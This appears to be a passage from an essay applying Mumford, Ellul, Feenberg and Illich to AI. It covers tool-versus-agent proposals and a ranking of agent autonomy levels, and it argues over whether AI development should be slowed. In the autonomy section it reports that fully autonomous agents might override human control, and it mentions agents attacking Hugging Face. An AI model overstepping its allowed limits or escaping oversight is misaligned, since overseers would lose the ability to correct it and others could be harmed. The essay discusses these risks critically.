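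Competition is the greater difficulty. After British steamships helped defeat China in the Opium War of 1839–42, Chinese reformers hoped to adopt Western machines while keeping Chinese values. Hui thinks this failed because adopting the machines meant adopting a way of thinking as well. But a different cosmotechnics would also have had to defend China against the steamships.

### Who controls the design?

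In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side for about six thousand years. Democratic technics is small in scale, and a craftsman or farmer actively directs it even when he uses machines. Authoritarian technics organises people into one vast system, as in the labour armies that built the pyramids. Mumford thought that authoritarian technics had returned in a far more powerful form, and that even its managers were now trapped in it.

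Mumford argued that people accept this because the system offers them a "magnificent bribe" of food, housing, transport, medicine and entertainment, on condition that they take whatever it supplies and ask for nothing else. He agreed that these goods were real, but he wanted to cut the system back enough to leave room for other purposes, for instance by redesigning cities for walkers. He also told the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who took over his spacecraft by hand in 1962 after the automatic controls malfunctioned. Glenn could do this only because engineers had given him manual controls, so the story makes a good case for designing machines that people can override.

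Some of Mumford's history makes small workshops look better than they were. He wrote that no slave-driver's whip had left its mark on the pottery of fifth-century Athens, but slaves probably made some of it. He also complained of "often lethal" hospital routines in childbirth. Yet American deaths in childbirth had fallen by more than 90% in the previous thirty years, as hospital births became normal and doctors gained antibiotics and blood transfusions. He described democratic technics as relatively weak, so anyone who adopted it would be at a disadvantage against a stronger rival.

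Ellul thought it "a grave illusion" to expect democratic control of a modern economy, because experts find voters' decisions oversimplified and incoherent. In *Perspectives on Our Age* he described politicians who choose from files prepared by experts and then depend on officials who can quietly do nothing. According to The New Atlantis, Ellul accepted that people could govern individual technologies and denied only that they could still control technique as a whole. Both could be true, much as drivers in a traffic jam can steer their own cars even though none of them can clear the road.

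Feenberg disagrees with Ellul about what democracy could achieve. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he argues that social interests help determine which workable design becomes standard, as they did with the bicycle, so people who were left out can change the standard. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed or injured about 5,000 people between 1816, when reformers first proposed regulation, and 1852, when Congress imposed effective rules. Safer boilers cost more, so an owner who was the only one to buy them would have had higher costs than his rivals. The law required every owner to buy them, and engineers came to regard safety as part of good boiler design.

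Feenberg's other well-known example is Minitel. In the early 1980s the French telephone authority began giving households free terminals for looking up telephone numbers, train times and news. Officials had designed the system to distribute information, but users soon found ways to send one another messages, and chat, much of it flirtatious or pornographic, became one of its most popular uses.

Both cases show that people outside the technical professions can change a technology's purpose, which counts against step 3 for individual devices. But the telephone authority charged for time online, so it had a good reason to give users what they wanted. The boiler law both corrected the measure and removed the penalty for restraint, but it took 36 years. Democratic decisions can also protect the wrong people. The English councils that delayed electricity answered to voters, and residents who already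 have enough power can block a wind farm that others need.

AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the notes, show what wider control would mean in practice. Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, applies Mumford's ideas to them. Much of his argument rests on a disputed theory about the two halves of the brain, but he also asks a useful question that doesn't depend on it: what happens to the time saved? A doctor who sees 20 patients for 15 minutes each works for 300 minutes. If the scribe saves two minutes per patient, she can spend them talking, or the clinic can fit in 23 patients at 13 minutes each. Patients waiting for an appointment may prefer the extra appointments. Feenberg argues that doctors and patients should have a say in such decisions, along with the clinic's managers and the software company.

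### Illich and the speed of a car

The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich thought that tools could grow until they defeated their own purpose. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he described two thresholds: a tool clearly helps people once it passes the first, but growth beyond the second does them more harm than good. He dated medicine's first threshold to about 1913, when patients began to have a better than even chance of being helped by a trained doctor, and its second to the 1950s, when he thought medicine was creating new kinds of illness. The second date was premature at best, because vaccines and heart treatment have saved millions of lives since then.

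His calculation about cars is more persuasive. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he estimated that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. This is less than five miles an hour. The general formula is:

true speed = *D*/(*T* + *C*/*w*)

Here *D* is the yearly distance, *T* the hours of driving, *C* the yearly cost and *w* the driver's hourly pay. The table uses invented figures for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year at 30 miles an hour in a car that costs $6,000 a year.

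| Hourly pay | True speed | True speed if the car is twice as fast and costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 12 mph | 9 mph |
| $30 | 19 mph | 18 mph |
| $60 | 23 mph | 27 mph |

The faster car saves time only for the highest-paid driver. For the others it has passed Illich's second threshold, although it would be faster in every test drive. If shops and employers move farther apart because well-paid drivers can still reach them, the lowest-paid driver may have to buy the faster car anyway. Illich called this a "radical monopoly", in which a product makes itself hard to live without. He wanted communities to set a speed limit of about 15 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a bicycle.

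The calculation corrects an incomplete measure by including the hours spent earning the cost of the car. But average speed is incomplete too. A car can take a sick child to a hospital thirty miles away in an hour, which matters more to the parents than their average speed over the year. A single speed limit for everyone would also need exceptions for ambulances and fire engines, and someone would have to decide who else should get one.

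Illich accepted some modern tools. He called a tool "convivial" if people can use it easily, as often as they like, for purposes they choose. He considered the telephone convivial because the company that owns the line does not decide what callers say to each other.

### Tools instead of agents

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply Illich's distinction to AI. They recommend AI that people use as a tool for a specific problem, such as predicting a protein's structure, over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. They support "post-growth" economics, in which rich countries would stop pursuing economic growth as a goal. In their view, we can't expect AI to be aligned with human well-being if the economy that produces it isn't.

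They would also replace optimising with satisficing, by which they mean meeting several minimum needs at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. In the earlier table of measured and unmeasured goods, a system that put all 10 units of effort into the measured good *a* left welfare at 3.16. If it stopped once *a* reached 4, people could put the other 6 units into the unmeasured good *b*, and welfare would be 4.45, almost the best possible. Satisficing is a good answer to incomplete measures because the designer needn't have thought of *b*.

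But a system told to make sure it reaches 4 has the nuclear planners' problem, since it can always use more resources to make success a little more likely. The instruction therefore has to limit effort as well as the result. O'Neill and colleagues propose such limits for society, including caps on data centres' energy use and on the computing power available for AI.

O'Neill and colleagues' account of the danger is less convincing. They claim that building very capable AI in a growing economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, but developers don't train language models to raise national income. Investors who want growth do affect which products companies build and how soon they sell them. To end the race between companies, O'Neill and colleagues suggest non-profit laboratories with collective ownership, or an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.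 But OpenAI began as a non-profit and still joined the race. An international laboratory could end the rivalry among its members, but not their rivalry with countries that stayed outside.

They also want AI to do the work that people dislike. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most open to automation were less satisfying, based on estimates from 2013. With estimates from 2023, which account for language models, the pattern weakened or even reversed. These estimates cover which jobs AI could affect, not which ones employers will cut, but they suggest that companies won't automate only the drudgery unless somebody gives them a reason to.

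In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) set a different limit. They accept some agents and rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up. The home-care agency examples here are invented.

| Level | What the AI model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | Summarises a carer's notes |
| Router | Which of several paths a program takes | Sends a message to the nurse or to billing |
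| Tool call | Which tool to use, and how | Looks up a free time for a visit |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Rearranges the day's visits when a carer is ill |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own scheduling program and puts it to use |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because errors accumulate and people have fewer chances to step in. At the top level, an agent that can run any code it writes might override human control altogether. They acknowledge that more autonomy could also bring benefits, such as guiding a blind person on a busy staircase, but they think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

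All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. The attack supports their warning, but it also shows that the limit they propose is hard to apply. They object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay within constraints. To produce their ranking, they sorted published claims about the values at stake and did not measure how often systems at each level do harm. A simple router that misdirects emergency calls could kill more people than an autonomous agent on an isolated computer.

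Keeping a person in control also takes time. If an agent takes 500 actions and someone spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than four hours. A tired employee will start to approve actions without reading them, and a company that drops the checks will finish sooner. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, predicted in 2016 that tools would tend to turn into agents for this reason. The proposals for tools and for partly autonomous agents address the problem of incomplete measures by keeping a person who can notice what the measures miss. If competition is removing that person, the proposals need help from the law.

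### Whose values?

An obedient AI system can still serve the wrong people. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV argues that alignment, or making AI act on the values people give it, isn't enough if a few people decide what those values are. Marcuse raised the same question of who sets the standard, and better engineering can't answer it. If the owners of the leading systems all wanted the same thing, perfectly aligned AI would make it easier for them to get it.

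Developers have made one small attempt to consult more widely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a model on the result. The public's principles and the company's own overlapped by about half. Ordinary people can therefore help write such rules, but Anthropic chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and nobody consulted users in other countries.

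The pope also asks for slower adoption of AI and an end to "armed" competition. Slower adoption would give a hospital or school time to notice what a system leaves out, which Wiener considered necessary for using such machines safely. Unlike Ellul and Borgmann, Leo addresses competition directly, but he can only appeal to the consciences of people who fear losing to less scrupulous rivals.

### The price of holding back

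The most common reply to all these proposals is that limits lead to deaths and reduce wealth. O'Neill and colleagues describe a movement called effective accelerationism, whose supporters believe that everything good comes from growth and that markets should guide technology with few restraints. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen bluntly argued that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder".

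The word "murder" is absurd for a decision to test something first, but a delay can lead to real deaths. Suppose that delaying AI by one year would postpone medical discoveries and so lead to a million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks AI carries a serious risk of extinction will readily believe that a delay could do this, while someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will see only the million deaths. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, and a delay could even raise the risk if a more careless developer took the lead.

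Most proposals in this dispute don't concern extinction, and their drawbacks are easier to compare. A clinic can try longer appointments for six months and measure how its waiting list changes. A city can close one street to cars. People can reverse either change if they dislike the result, which is a good reason to begin with limits of this kind.

None of this binds a rival who ignores it, but rivals can check some promises much more easily than others. No inspector could confirm that a foreign government had adopted non-power or let dao guide its engineers. A large data centre needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, so governments could at least begin to verify a cap on computing. The cap would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, developers could do eight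 times as much under a fixed cap after three years.
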